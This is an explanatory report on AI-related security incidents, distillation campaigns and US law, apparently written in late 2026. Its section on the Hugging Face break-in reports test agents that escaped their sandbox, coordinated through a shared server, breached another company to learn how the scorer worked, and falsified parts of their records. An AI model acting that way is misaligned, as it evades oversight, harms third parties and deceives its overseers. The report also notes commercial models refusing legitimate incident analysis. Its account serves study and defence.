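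On 20 August the judge acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. He found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government or that Ding had intended to give it the secrets. According to the ruling, as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), the evidence suggested only that by late 2023 Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government". The courts have therefore established that Ding stole trade secrets for a business, but not that he did so for the Chinese state. Prosecutors also offered no evidence that he had forwarded the documents to anyone, or even opened them after uploading them.

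On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to a year in prison, minus one day, and two years of supervised release. His lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that he must also pay just over $189,000 for Google's losses and a $25,000 fine, though Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, puts the fine at $2,500. In October the State Department sanctioned Ding's business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

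### Other insider cases

Google had lost secrets to a departing engineer before. Anthony Levandowski, who worked on its self-driving cars, downloaded thousands of files from an internal server and later joined Uber. He pleaded guilty to one count in 2020 and was sentenced to 18 months in prison. The judge called it "the biggest trade secret crime I have ever seen", according to the U.S. Department of Justice. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021, before he began serving his sentence.

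A company can sue a former employee without waiting for prosecutors. In August 2025, xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its Grok models before leaving for OpenAI. Within days, a judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI there. The order did not establish that he had stolen anything. It came much faster than a criminal verdict would have, and civil courts can act on weaker proof, but such an order would do little against someone who had already moved abroad.

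North Korean remote workers are a different problem because they get jobs at American companies using stolen or borrowed identities. An accomplice in the United States receives the work laptop and keeps it running at home, and the worker controls it from abroad while appearing to log in from an American address. In July 2025, a US court sentenced Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman who ran such a "laptop farm", to eight and a half years in prison. Her scheme had placed workers at more than 300 US companies and earned over $17 million. Most of these workers aim to earn wages for the North Korean government, but the FBI has warned that some copy their employer's code and demand a ransom for it.

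KnowBe4, a security training company, hired one of them in 2024 after four video interviews and a background check. The check found nothing wrong because the stolen identity belonged to a real American. KnowBe4 noticed the deception when the worker's new laptop began loading malicious software. Laptop farms work for the same reason Ding's borrowed badge did, which is that companies assume a person is wherever their laptop or badge is.

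### What prosecution can prevent

Ding's first uploads were more than 19 months old when Google referred the case to the FBI on 5 January 2024. Agents learned that he had a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7 January, obtained a warrant and searched his home on the 6th, taking his devices and passport. A week later they searched his online accounts. The Disruptive Technology Strike Force, a joint effort of the Justice and Commerce Departments, then supported the prosecution.

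The government acted too late to stop Ding from copying the documents, but perhaps in time to stop him from using them. If Google had waited two more days, he might have been in Beijing with the documents on his own laptop. In their haste, the agents questioned him without reading him his rights, and the judge barred the interview from the trial.

Supporters of prosecution also expect it to deter others. Google's vice president of regulatory affairs said the verdict sent "a clear message", and Chhabria cited deterrence when he refused to let Ding avoid prison. The defence argued that the publicity and the end of Ding's career were deterrent enough. The size of the effect is unknown because nobody can count the engineers who considered stealing but decided against it.

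Ding was aware of the risk. He told a colleague in late 2023 that he wouldn't dare return to the United States for some time, yet he carried on and returned briefly the next month. Levandowski's sentence, which came while Ding worked at Google, had not deterred him either. Deterrence probably works best on people who plan to stay in the United States and have a career to lose. It should have less effect on someone about to emigrate, and very little on an intelligence officer who never enters the country.

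The espionage acquittal may also make prosecutors more careful about which charge they bring. *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* (Adams and Brown, 2026) points out that timing, and even a defendant's ineptitude, can undermine proof of intent to help a foreign government. The theft charge does not require that proof and still allows up to ten years in prison per count.

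Criminal investigations can help other companies before a trial ends, because they reveal how thieves work. The FBI and two federal departments published signs of North Korean job fraud in May 2022. KnowBe4 still fell for this kind of fraud two years later, so a public warning does not protect every company. In Ding's case, the first indictment described his copying through the Notes app in March 2024, so other AI developers could check their own systems for the same method almost two years before the jury reached its verdict.

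## Break-ins at AI companies, from OpenAI in 2023 to Hugging Face in 2026

Unlike Ding, who could open Google's documents because he worked there, outsiders have to break in. Three intrusions at AI companies are documented well enough to show what the intruders reached. A hacker read an internal forum at OpenAI in 2023, and Russian state hackers read Microsoft's email starting late that year. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out long tasks) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

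### OpenAI's forum

Early in 2023, a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their latest technology. The New York Times revealed the breach in July 2024. According to Reuters' *OpenAI’s internal AI details stolen in 2023 breach, NYT reports* (2024), the hacker took details about the design of the company's technology but did not reach the systems where it builds and keeps its models. This means the theft did not include model weights.

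At a company meeting in April 2023, OpenAI's executives told staff that a hacker had broken into an internal forum, and they also informed the board (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*). They did not tell the public, on the grounds that the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners. They also did not tell the FBI, and they believed the hacker had no link to a foreign government (Fortune, 2024). The FBI might have been able to check that belief against its own intelligence. Outsiders still don't know how OpenAI noticed the hacker or how long the hacker had access.

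The breach led Leopold Aschenbrenner, a technical programme manager, to warn the board that OpenAI was not doing enough to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in spring 2024 and told the Times that his warning was not the reason.

### Microsoft's email

Microsoft develops its own AI models and has supplied OpenAI with much of its computing power. In late November 2023, hackers from Russia's foreign intelligence service guessed the password of an old test account at Microsoft. The account did not require a second proof of identity, which RAND's scale calls for even at SL1, so the hackers got in without their most advanced methods. They then read the email of senior executives and of security and legal staff. Microsoft said they were initially trying to find out what the company knew about them.

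Microsoft detected the intrusion on 12 January 2024, about seven weeks after it began. It informed law enforcement and told the public a week later. It said then that it had no evidence that the hackers had reached source code or AI systems, but in March it reported that they had used information from the stolen emails to get into some of its source code repositories. In April, CISA said that the hackers had also taken emails between Microsoft and federal agencies, and ordered the agencies to replace any exposed passwords.

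### Breaches through suppliers

Some intruders reach an AI company through the products it buys, as Cathedral did at Anthropic in October 2026. In November 2025, a thief took data from Mixpanel, which analysed how people used OpenAI's website for software developers. The data included names and email addresses but, according to OpenAI, no conversations, passwords or payment details. Mixpanel discovered the theft on 9 November but did not give OpenAI the affected data until the 25th, so for more than two weeks OpenAI could not tell which users to warn.

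Attackers can also get in through shared software. VentureBeat describes four incidents across three frontier developers in which the weak point was the process of building and publishing software. In May 2026, malicious code that copies itself got into TanStack, a set of free tools for building websites. A security firm detected it within 20 minutes, but within hours it had spread to the French AI developer Mistral, the software company UiPath and more than 160 software packages. To get past code review, the code labelled some of its changes as the work of Anthropic's Claude. Another of the four incidents involved no attacker and happened because someone had left a line out of the file that lists what to exclude from a published package.

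### The attack on Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced that a system of AI agents had broken into part of its network. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) does not identify the attacker, because the company did not yet know who it was. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own.

The agents had been taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI says it had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and had tried to cut the agents off from the internet. They could still fetch software from a shared internal server. Agents used this server to leave one another messages, then exploited a previously unknown flaw in it to get online. Most of the activity came from a research model OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not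 intend to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, played a smaller part.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the best account of the attack's scale. METR, which tests AI models, sent two staff members and a contractor to OpenAI for six days. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

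Many of these agents had tasks that appear to have been impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI says the agents attacked the other company to find solutions to copy. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they had already found a way to produce the answers but wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them.

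Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran commands on 41 of the "workers" that process datasets for Hugging Face. They obtained passwords and keys, a limited amount of internal data and four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours, they went from controlling one worker to having administrator-level access in several groups of computers. People quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks* said a talented hacker would typically need a couple of weeks for such an attack.

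Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had changed its public models or datasets, and its published software was clean. The agents altered a private code repository and proposed a change to the company's code, but the change never went into use. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the agents also got into four accounts on other online services.

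Hugging Face detected the intrusion through its own monitoring, which uses a language model to pick out real threats from routine alerts. The break-in happened mostly over a weekend. The company later changed its system so that serious alerts reach staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that its weekend response had been too slow.

### The warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and investigators traced the activity to ExploitGym. On-call staff advised that the test could continue.

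The agents then used the shared server so heavily that it went down on 4 July. The next day, staff discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the server, fixed the flaws it had found and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. By 8 July, agents were back on the internet. The managers responsible for incidents had not understood that agents were communicating with one another.

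Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed these signs or failed to act on them, and OpenAI accepts that some could have led to an earlier response. Google's investigators had made a similar mistake with Ding when they didn't look for earlier uploads.

OpenAI has since expanded its automatic monitoring of the reasoning that models write down as they work. It says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The claim is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly, but OpenAI made the estimate itself and already knew what to look for.

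On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, OpenAI received an alert about other agents attacking its internal systems. While investigating, it found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files the agents had stored, and on 20 July Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced some of them after the break-in. Hugging Face's public announcement therefore helped OpenAI recognise its own agents as the attackers.

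Hugging Face had reported the breach to law enforcement by 16 July, though the exact date is not public. OpenAI said it had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities. A person familiar with the matter told Business Standard that OpenAI's contact with the government began when it learned of the breach. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, had been briefed by 23 July, according to CNA's *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue*.

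In September, OpenAI said it had notified dozens of organisations about harmful or unexpected activity by its models during training and tests. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* cites newspaper reports that the organisations included the Commerce and Education Departments and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

### Why Hugging Face used a Chinese model

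Hugging Face first tried to use commercial AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attackers. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from a hacker. Forlini identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused a large part of the work.

Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and finished in hours work that usually takes days. It ran the model on its own computers, so neither the attackers' data nor the stolen passwords went to Z.ai or anyone else.

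The company advised other firms to test a capable model that they can run themselves before they need it in an emergency, but it did not conclude that commercial models should drop their safeguards. AI developers could also approve known security teams in advance. This would be safer than helping anyone who claims to be investigating an attack, because a hacker could claim the same. The problem is more serious for suppliers such as Hugging Face than for frontier developers, which can run their own models without the usual restrictions.

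### AI systems as insiders

A company may also need to treat an AI system with broad access as a possible insider. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* points out that the attacker Hugging Face described was OpenAI's own AI. OpenAI had given its agents a shared password for the internal server, and they used it to set up their first message board without exploiting any flaw. Like human insiders, the agents had authorised access, but nobody had bribed, threatened or planted them, and they did the damage while trying to complete the task OpenAI had set. Background checks and the threat of prison don't work on an AI system, and a single model can act as hundreds of insiders working together. But a company can read much of a model's reasoning, unlike an employee's. The Hugging Face case only partly fits the idea of an insider, because the agents had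 narrow permissions and broke into almost everything else. A coding assistant that can already read and change most of a company's code is a clearer example.

### Detection, disclosure and the weights

Hugging Face noticed its intruders within days, much faster than Microsoft noticed its own, but Hugging Face's were also much easier to notice because most of the agents' 17,600 actions failed and each failure left a trace. A patient human spy might try only a few routes and leave little behind. METR also found that some of the agents had falsified small passages of their own records, in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, though OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs its monitors rely on.

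OpenAI told its staff about the 2023 breach, but the public learned of it 15 months later, and only because people spoke to journalists. There may be similar cases that nobody has disclosed. Some laws now require developers to report certain incidents, but companies still largely control what outsiders can learn. For example, OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, although METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important beyond what the report notes. METR also did not check OpenAI's account. According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigators to be able to run the models involved, see complete records and interview staff.

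These cases are poor evidence about weight theft because, as far as outsiders know, none of the three intruders was looking for weights. The Russian hackers were trying to find out what Microsoft knew about them, and the AI agents were trying to pass a test. No theft of weights from a frontier developer has yet been confirmed. On 19 July, agents gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's research cloud and access to the service that stores its passwords and keys. OpenAI has not reported losing any weights as a result, but a thief looking for weights would have used that access differently, and outsiders cannot tell how far the thief would have got.

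## Copying models through their answers: the joint US warning of September 2026

A rival can acquire some of a model's abilities without breaking in, by asking the model many questions and training another model on the answers. This is called distillation, and it can work on any model that a company sells access to. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, published on 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of covertly distilling American models. China's government rejected the accusation the next day.

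### How distillation works

Developers call the model that gives the answers the "teacher" and the model that learns from them the "student". To make its student better at repairing software, for example, a company prepares a large set of programming problems. A script sends them to the teacher through the same paid service that other customers use. The company then discards the bad answers, which is easy with code because it can run the code to see whether it works. It trains the student on the remaining problems and answers until the student tends to answer as the teacher did. With enough varied examples, the student also improves on problems outside the original set.

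The teacher's reasoning is often more useful to a student than its final answers, because the student can learn the method as well as the result. Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, but developers may hide these steps from customers. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* describes one way around this, in which the distiller takes a finished answer and prompts the model to make up an account of how it got there. This account may differ from the model's real reasoning, but a student can still learn from it.

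The distiller doesn't need the teacher's weights, because the student has its own. But the distiller gets much less than a thief who steals the teacher's weights. The student improves mainly in the areas the questions cover, and its size and earlier training limit how much it can learn. The distiller learns little about how the developer built the teacher, and still needs chips to train and run the student.

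The teacher's safeguards mostly don't carry over either. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* warned that illicitly distilled models lack necessary safeguards. A distiller has no use for the teacher's refusals and can discard them, so the student learns how to answer but not when to decline. The company that trains the student can add safeguards afterwards.

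### Permitted and covert distillation

Most distillation is ordinary engineering. Frontier developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost customers less, as Anthropic acknowledges. Some developers also publish models and allow others to distil them.

American companies object to competitors distilling their models secretly and without permission. Just Security calls distillation adversarial when it relies on fraudulent accounts, systems built to avoid detection and deliberate evasion of a developer's defences. These are better tests than the number of requests, because a large company with an honest use for a model can also send millions.

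At least one American company has done the same. Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its models, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*.

### What the companies had already reported

In early 2025, soon after DeepSeek's chatbot became the most popular free iPhone app, OpenAI said that it and Microsoft had been banning accounts they suspected of distillation. DeepSeek was among the companies OpenAI investigated.

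In February 2026, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had together held more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft*. In a letter to two US senators on 10 June, it accused operators linked to Alibaba of a larger campaign. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of illicitly accessing Claude AI model* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that the alleged campaign involved 28.8 million exchanges and nearly 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June.

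That works out at about 1,150 exchanges per account, or 26 a day over the 45 days. A programmer who uses Claude at work could easily have that many. Some accounts were probably much busier than average, but a developer still can't rely on looking for unusually heavy users. It also has to find groups of accounts that behave alike.

Anthropic counted the exchanges in its own records, so it should know how many there were. Outsiders have less reason to trust its claim about who was behind them. The company also has an interest in the matter, since it used the letter to ask Congress to tighten chip export controls and penalize developers that run such campaigns.

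The White House had already warned about distillation in a memo of 23 April. In it, Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of distillation on an industrial scale (WYSU, 2026). He promised that the government would alert American companies, let them coordinate their defences, help them develop good practices and look for ways to hold foreign actors accountable, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that this plan would frighten China's AI companies. If Anthropic is right about Alibaba, the doubt was justified, because Alibaba's campaign started the day before the memo and continued for six weeks after it. NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of 5 June, also mentioned distillation.

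### The joint warning

The September warning was much more specific. The NSA, CISA and FBI said that the six companies had together extracted billions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write, in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. They listed the American models that each company had used and the abilities it wanted:

| Company | Period | American models | Abilities sought |
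|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok | Reasoning, writing, legal work, use of tools |
| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok | Software engineering, mathematics |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude, GPT | Software engineering, customer service, image creation |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude, Gemini | Reasoning, software engineering |
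| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude, GPT | Coding, use of tools |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT, Claude | Reasoning |

Z.AI makes GLM-5.2, the model Hugging Face used to investigate its July break-in. The agencies also said Moonshot had used GPT-4o to train its Kimi K2 model and a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

American developers restrict access from China, so the companies allegedly used intermediaries called "transfer stations", which pass requests on and hide where they came from. They also used cloud providers and services that resell many developers' models. If a developer blocked one route, software automatically switched to another. The companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams to save money, and they tested the quality of the answers in case a developer had started deliberately degrading them.

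Many other people use these intermediaries. Lawfare reported in July 2026 that the customers include Chinese students, professors, programmers and hobbyists, who can pay 70 to 90 percent less than the official price for Claude. A request that arrives through one of these intermediaries is therefore evidence that someone is evading the rules, but not that they are distilling the model. If a developer requires in-person identity checks, account suppliers may travel to low-income countries to recruit someone who can pass them.

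In their section on attribution, the agencies name companies, models and periods, but they don't publish the underlying records or show how they traced the requests. They may have left this out to protect intelligence sources. Some of their claims, such as which answers went into which Chinese model, would be hard to establish from an American company's records alone. That suggests the agencies had other sources, although developers can sometimes guess at such a link from similarities between two models.

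Some entries in the lists are also hard to reconcile with the dates. The agencies say that DeepSeek's distillation for its R1 and V3 models took place between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of the models it used includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. R1 came out in early 2025, before several of the models it was supposedly distilled from. Later updates to DeepSeek's models may explain some of this. Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, so nobody would need a false account to learn from it. These problems are a reason to be careful with individual entries, but they don't refute the main accusation, which Anthropic's separate reports support for four of the six companies.

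The agencies also mix distillation with other conduct. They say that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write and analyse its own software. That may have broken Anthropic's rules, but using a tool to write code is different from training a model on the tool's answers.

### What the government added

The warning gave the accusation official backing. Until then, much of the detailed public evidence had come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accused. The agencies also went beyond Anthropic's claims. They named StepFun and Z.AI, which Anthropic had not accused in February or June, and described distillation by Alibaba in late 2025, months before the campaign in Anthropic's letter.

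The agencies could also combine evidence from competitors. Anthropic sees requests to Claude but not to GPT or Gemini, and the NSA, CISA and FBI say that the Chinese companies spread their activity across providers so that no single provider would notice. Developers have commercial reasons not to show one another their customer records, but a government agency can compare what each reports. The agencies want this exchange to become routine. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists internet addresses, third-party services, query volumes and timing patterns among the details they want companies to share.

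A public accusation by three agencies also matters diplomatically. It came shortly before a planned meeting between President Trump and Xi Jinping, and The Next Web observed that governments tend to publish such documents shortly before they discuss sanctions.

The advisory has no legal force. It did not penalise the six companies or oblige American developers or cloud providers to do anything. The agencies said only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", not that the government had ordered them.

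### Replies from China

China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless on 9 September. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reported that the ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and said that some American firms had disclosed distilling many Chinese models. The ministry threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as an excuse to suppress Chinese companies. It also objected to security agencies intervening in ordinary business on behalf of private companies, according to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026).

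Most of this reply defends distillation in general, and less of it addresses the claim that the companies used disguised accounts to get around restrictions. The comparison with American firms is also incomplete. Developers that publish open models usually expect others to build on them, but Anthropic and OpenAI forbid what the six companies allegedly did.

Mao Ning, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman, attributed China's progress to self-reliance, though she said she had not read the specific reports, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026). Among the accused companies, Moonshot declined to comment, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*, and Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reported that DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.AI had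 not immediately responded.

### How much distillation explains

The NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' development of AI models. They also call DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the data DeepSeek obtained through distillation. If the agencies are right, Chinese companies depend on American models for much of their progress, and cutting off access would slow them considerably.

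The published numbers cannot show this. Even if each of the 28.8 million exchanges in the alleged Alibaba campaign contained 2,000 tokens, the total would be about 58 billion, which is small compared with the trillions of tokens of general text that large language models first learn from. But developers use much less data late in training, when they teach a model to reason, write software and use tools, which are the abilities the companies allegedly wanted. Good examples are especially valuable at that stage.

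A proper test would be to train the same model twice, once with the distilled answers and once without, and compare the results. Only the Chinese companies could do that with their own models, and they have no reason to publish the outcome.

American officials also draw different lessons from distillation. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, said that it threatened to close the gap with American companies. On the day of the warning, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said of Chinese developers that "they can never get ahead of us" because they distil American models. Both could be partly right, because copying a leader's answers helps a follower catch up, but the follower would need its own methods to take the lead. The Chinese companies may also have such methods.

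### Breach of contract or theft

Distillation is not illegal in itself, as TechRadar's *FBI, NSA warn Chinese AI companies like DeepSeek and Alibaba* points out. The agencies say the companies violated the American developers' terms of use, which is a breach of contract but would not by itself prove theft. Linwei Ding took documents that Google had kept secret, whereas a distiller mostly collects answers that the developer sells to the public, which are difficult to call trade secrets. The argument for theft is stronger for hidden reasoning, which the developer tries to keep from customers. Using false identities may also break other laws. Anthropic's request for new penalties suggests it doesn't consider the existing ones sufficient.

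Just Security bases the case for government action more on national security than on the companies' property. Its concern is that the copied abilities could reach China's military and intelligence services, which draw on civilian technology. That risk would justify some government involvement even if no court ever called distillation theft. Protecting American companies from cheaper competitors would be a weaker justification. Many customers prefer Chinese models for their price, and in July dozens of start-ups urged the Trump administration to consider strict curbs only on the government's use of foreign models.

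### Why guarding the weights does not stop it

RAND's security levels do little against distillation because they protect the weights, which a distiller doesn't need to access. Limits on outgoing data can't stop it either, since the developer has to send answers to its customers. Better protection of the weights may even make distillation more attractive to a state that can no longer steal them. That protection is still worth having, because stolen weights would give the thief the whole model.

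A developer can prevent this kind of copying only by controlling who uses the model and how. The strictest option is not to sell it widely. Anthropic has limited Mythos, its most advanced model for cybersecurity, to participants in a programme called Project Glasswing. This gives distillers few chances to query the model, but it also excludes most legitimate customers, so the company earns less.

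Less drastic limits also have drawbacks. Help Net Security reports that the agencies recommend stronger identity checks and closer attention to accounts that run day and night or reach their maximum usage soon after opening. Identity checks reduce customers' privacy and can exclude people without the right documents. Watching for round-the-clock use may also flag honest businesses that run automated agents.

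The agencies also advise developers to make their models' answers less useful to suspected distillers. A developer can show less of the model's reasoning, vary how the model explains things or switch the customer to a weaker model without telling them. It can also use differential privacy, here meaning controlled random noise added to the answers. More noise makes copying harder but can make the model less accurate.

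The most troubling part of these measures is their secrecy. The Next Web objects that customers who are wrongly suspected would get worse answers and have no way of knowing. Even a very accurate detector could affect many people. If a developer had 10 million honest accounts and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, it would give worse service to 10,000 honest customers, even if it also caught all 25,000 accounts in a campaign the size of Alibaba's. Some of those customers might be relying on the answers for legal or medical work.

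Safety researchers are particularly at risk, because they also send models large numbers of systematic questions. The agencies say developers should tell researchers and outside evaluators when they change a model's responses, but a developer can only tell the ones it knows about. A student or a small foreign group might unknowingly publish findings about a deliberately weakened model.

A developer could avoid this by openly blocking or slowing the accounts it suspects, so that honest customers could appeal. But distillers would then know that the developer had caught them, and could move to other accounts.

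## The law that tells the NSA to write security guidance for AI

Section 6601 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), the yearly law on US defence policy, requires the NSA to write guidance on protecting AI from theft by foreign states. President Trump signed the act on 18 December 2025. The idea came from a bill that called for an "AI Security Playbook", but Congress left out the bill's deadlines and several of its most specific requirements. The NSA does not appear to have published the guidance by early December 2026.

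### The AI Security Center

Section 6601 gives the work to the NSA's AI Security Center. General Paul Nakasone, the agency's outgoing director, announced the Center on 28 September 2023, according to Fortune's *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia* (2023). A news report quoted in Schneier's *NSA AI Security Center* says an NSA study had identified the theft and sabotage of AI models as a major national security problem. The Center combined AI security work previously spread across the agency, and it belongs to the part of the NSA that works with private companies.

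In December 2024, Congress wrote the Center into law through Section 6504 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025. The Center's first main task was to write guidance against "counter-artificial intelligence", meaning techniques for probing or manipulating an AI system to undermine its security. Its second was to promote the safe use of AI in national security systems and the Defense Industrial Base, the companies that supply the US military. Neither task clearly covered the theft of a model from a private developer, although Federal News Network's *Here are the key tech workforce provisions in the 2025 intel authorization* (2024) reported that officials already wanted to work with leading AI companies on that problem. The NSA can't close the Center for three years after the law took effect, and must explain its reasons to Congress six months before closing it.

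The NSA now calls the Center the Super Intelligence Security Center, but its work still covers the same technologies. ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology* describes the executive order behind the change, which on 29 September 2026 directed agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications.

The NSA learns about foreign hackers from its signals intelligence, which can show whom they are targeting and how they get in, and from defending classified systems against many of the same hackers. But the NSA is not known to train frontier models, so it would need AI companies' help to judge which security measures their researchers could work under.

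### From playbook to guidance

The playbook was first proposed in Congress on 11 June 2025, in the House's *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025). The bill's sponsors were two Republicans and two Democrats, including the leaders of the subcommittee that oversees the NSA, according to the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Defend American AI Innovation* (2025). In November, Senators Todd Young, a Republican, and Mark Kelly, a Democrat, introduced a Senate bill, the *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025*. FedScoop described that bill as a playbook too, but its text uses only the term "guidance".

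Neither bill had become law by early 2026. The House Intelligence Committee instead put an "AI security playbook" into its own *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), which it sent to the full House on 28 November. The defence act that became law less than three weeks later contained a much shorter version, closer to the Senate's wording.

| | House bill, June 2025 | Senate bill, November 2025 | Section 6601, December 2025 |
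|---|---|---|---|
| Technologies | AI that would pose a "grave national security threat" if stolen | The same, plus the AI supply chain | "Advanced" AI, with no definition, plus the supply chain |
| Attackers | States and other well-resourced thieves | The same, plus saboteurs | Hostile states |
| Vulnerabilities to identify | Those of AI data centres and developers | Those of AI systems, the computers they run on and their suppliers | Those of advanced AI, with a focus on theft and sabotage |
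| Consulting companies | Required | Required | Optional |
| Classified material | May hold the detailed methods and intelligence | An optional annex, plus secret briefings for service providers | At the NSA's discretion |
| Publication | General advice for companies; a public report | Detailed advice for companies; a public report | To recipients the NSA chooses |
| Reports to Congress | After 90 and 270 days | After 180 and 365 days | None |

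Both bills defined the AI they covered by what it can do, giving as examples systems that match or exceed human experts in fields such as biological weapons, hacking, persuasion or AI research. That would have directed the NSA towards a handful of companies. Section 6601 lets the NSA decide which AI counts as advanced. The agency could write for the same companies or for everyone who builds AI, though broader guidance would probably be less useful to a frontier developer.

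The law covers a narrower group of attackers than the bills do. This matters little for hacking, since defences that stop a state should also stop a criminal gang. It matters more for theft by employees, because a company that looked only for foreign agents might miss an engineer who, like Linwei Ding, steals for his own start-up.

The bills also defined "technology theft" to include taking model weights or core algorithmic insights through hacking, insiders, side channels (indirect clues such as a machine's power use) or the "exploitation of public interfaces". The last of these would probably have covered distillation. Section 6601 uses the term without defining it, so the NSA can choose whether to cover distillation and algorithmic insights. Omitting the insights would be a serious gap, because RAND warns that stealing them could save an adversary years of work.

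The law kept almost none of the Senate bill's language on insiders. The bill called for advice on protecting weights, vetting staff, controlling network access and countering espionage. Section 6601 has no such list and calls for strategies against "cyber threats". The NSA could read the section's broader language on theft as covering insiders, but a document about hackers alone might also satisfy the law.

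The House bill covered only theft, but the Senate bill and the final law also cover sabotage. Section 6601 also requires the NSA to identify the parts of AI development that would help a rival most if the rival got access to them. These would include models that a company has not yet released. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, argues that the theft of unreleased models is a greater danger than the theft of models already on sale.

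The largest deletion was a study of the government's own role. The House bill would have required the NSA to identify which levels of security, if any, would need "substantial involvement" by the government in developing or overseeing advanced AI. The NSA would also have had to describe a hypothetical project to build such AI in a secure government facility, including how it would vet staff, control access and keep out spies. The bill stated that this part did not authorise any regulation. The Senate bill and the final law left the study out. It would have given Congress an official account of the government help that RAND thought SL5 would probably require. People who oppose a government-run AI project might fairly have worried that planning one would make it more likely.

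The House bill required the NSA to review companies' security policies, interview experts, hold round tables and visit facilities. It also required the NSA to work with a federally funded research centre that had studied how to protect models from states, a description that fits RAND's research. Under Section 6601, the NSA instead "may collaborate, on a voluntary basis" with companies and researchers, including by providing computing resources. This change is smaller than it looks, because the bills would have obliged only the NSA to ask, and companies could still have refused to answer.

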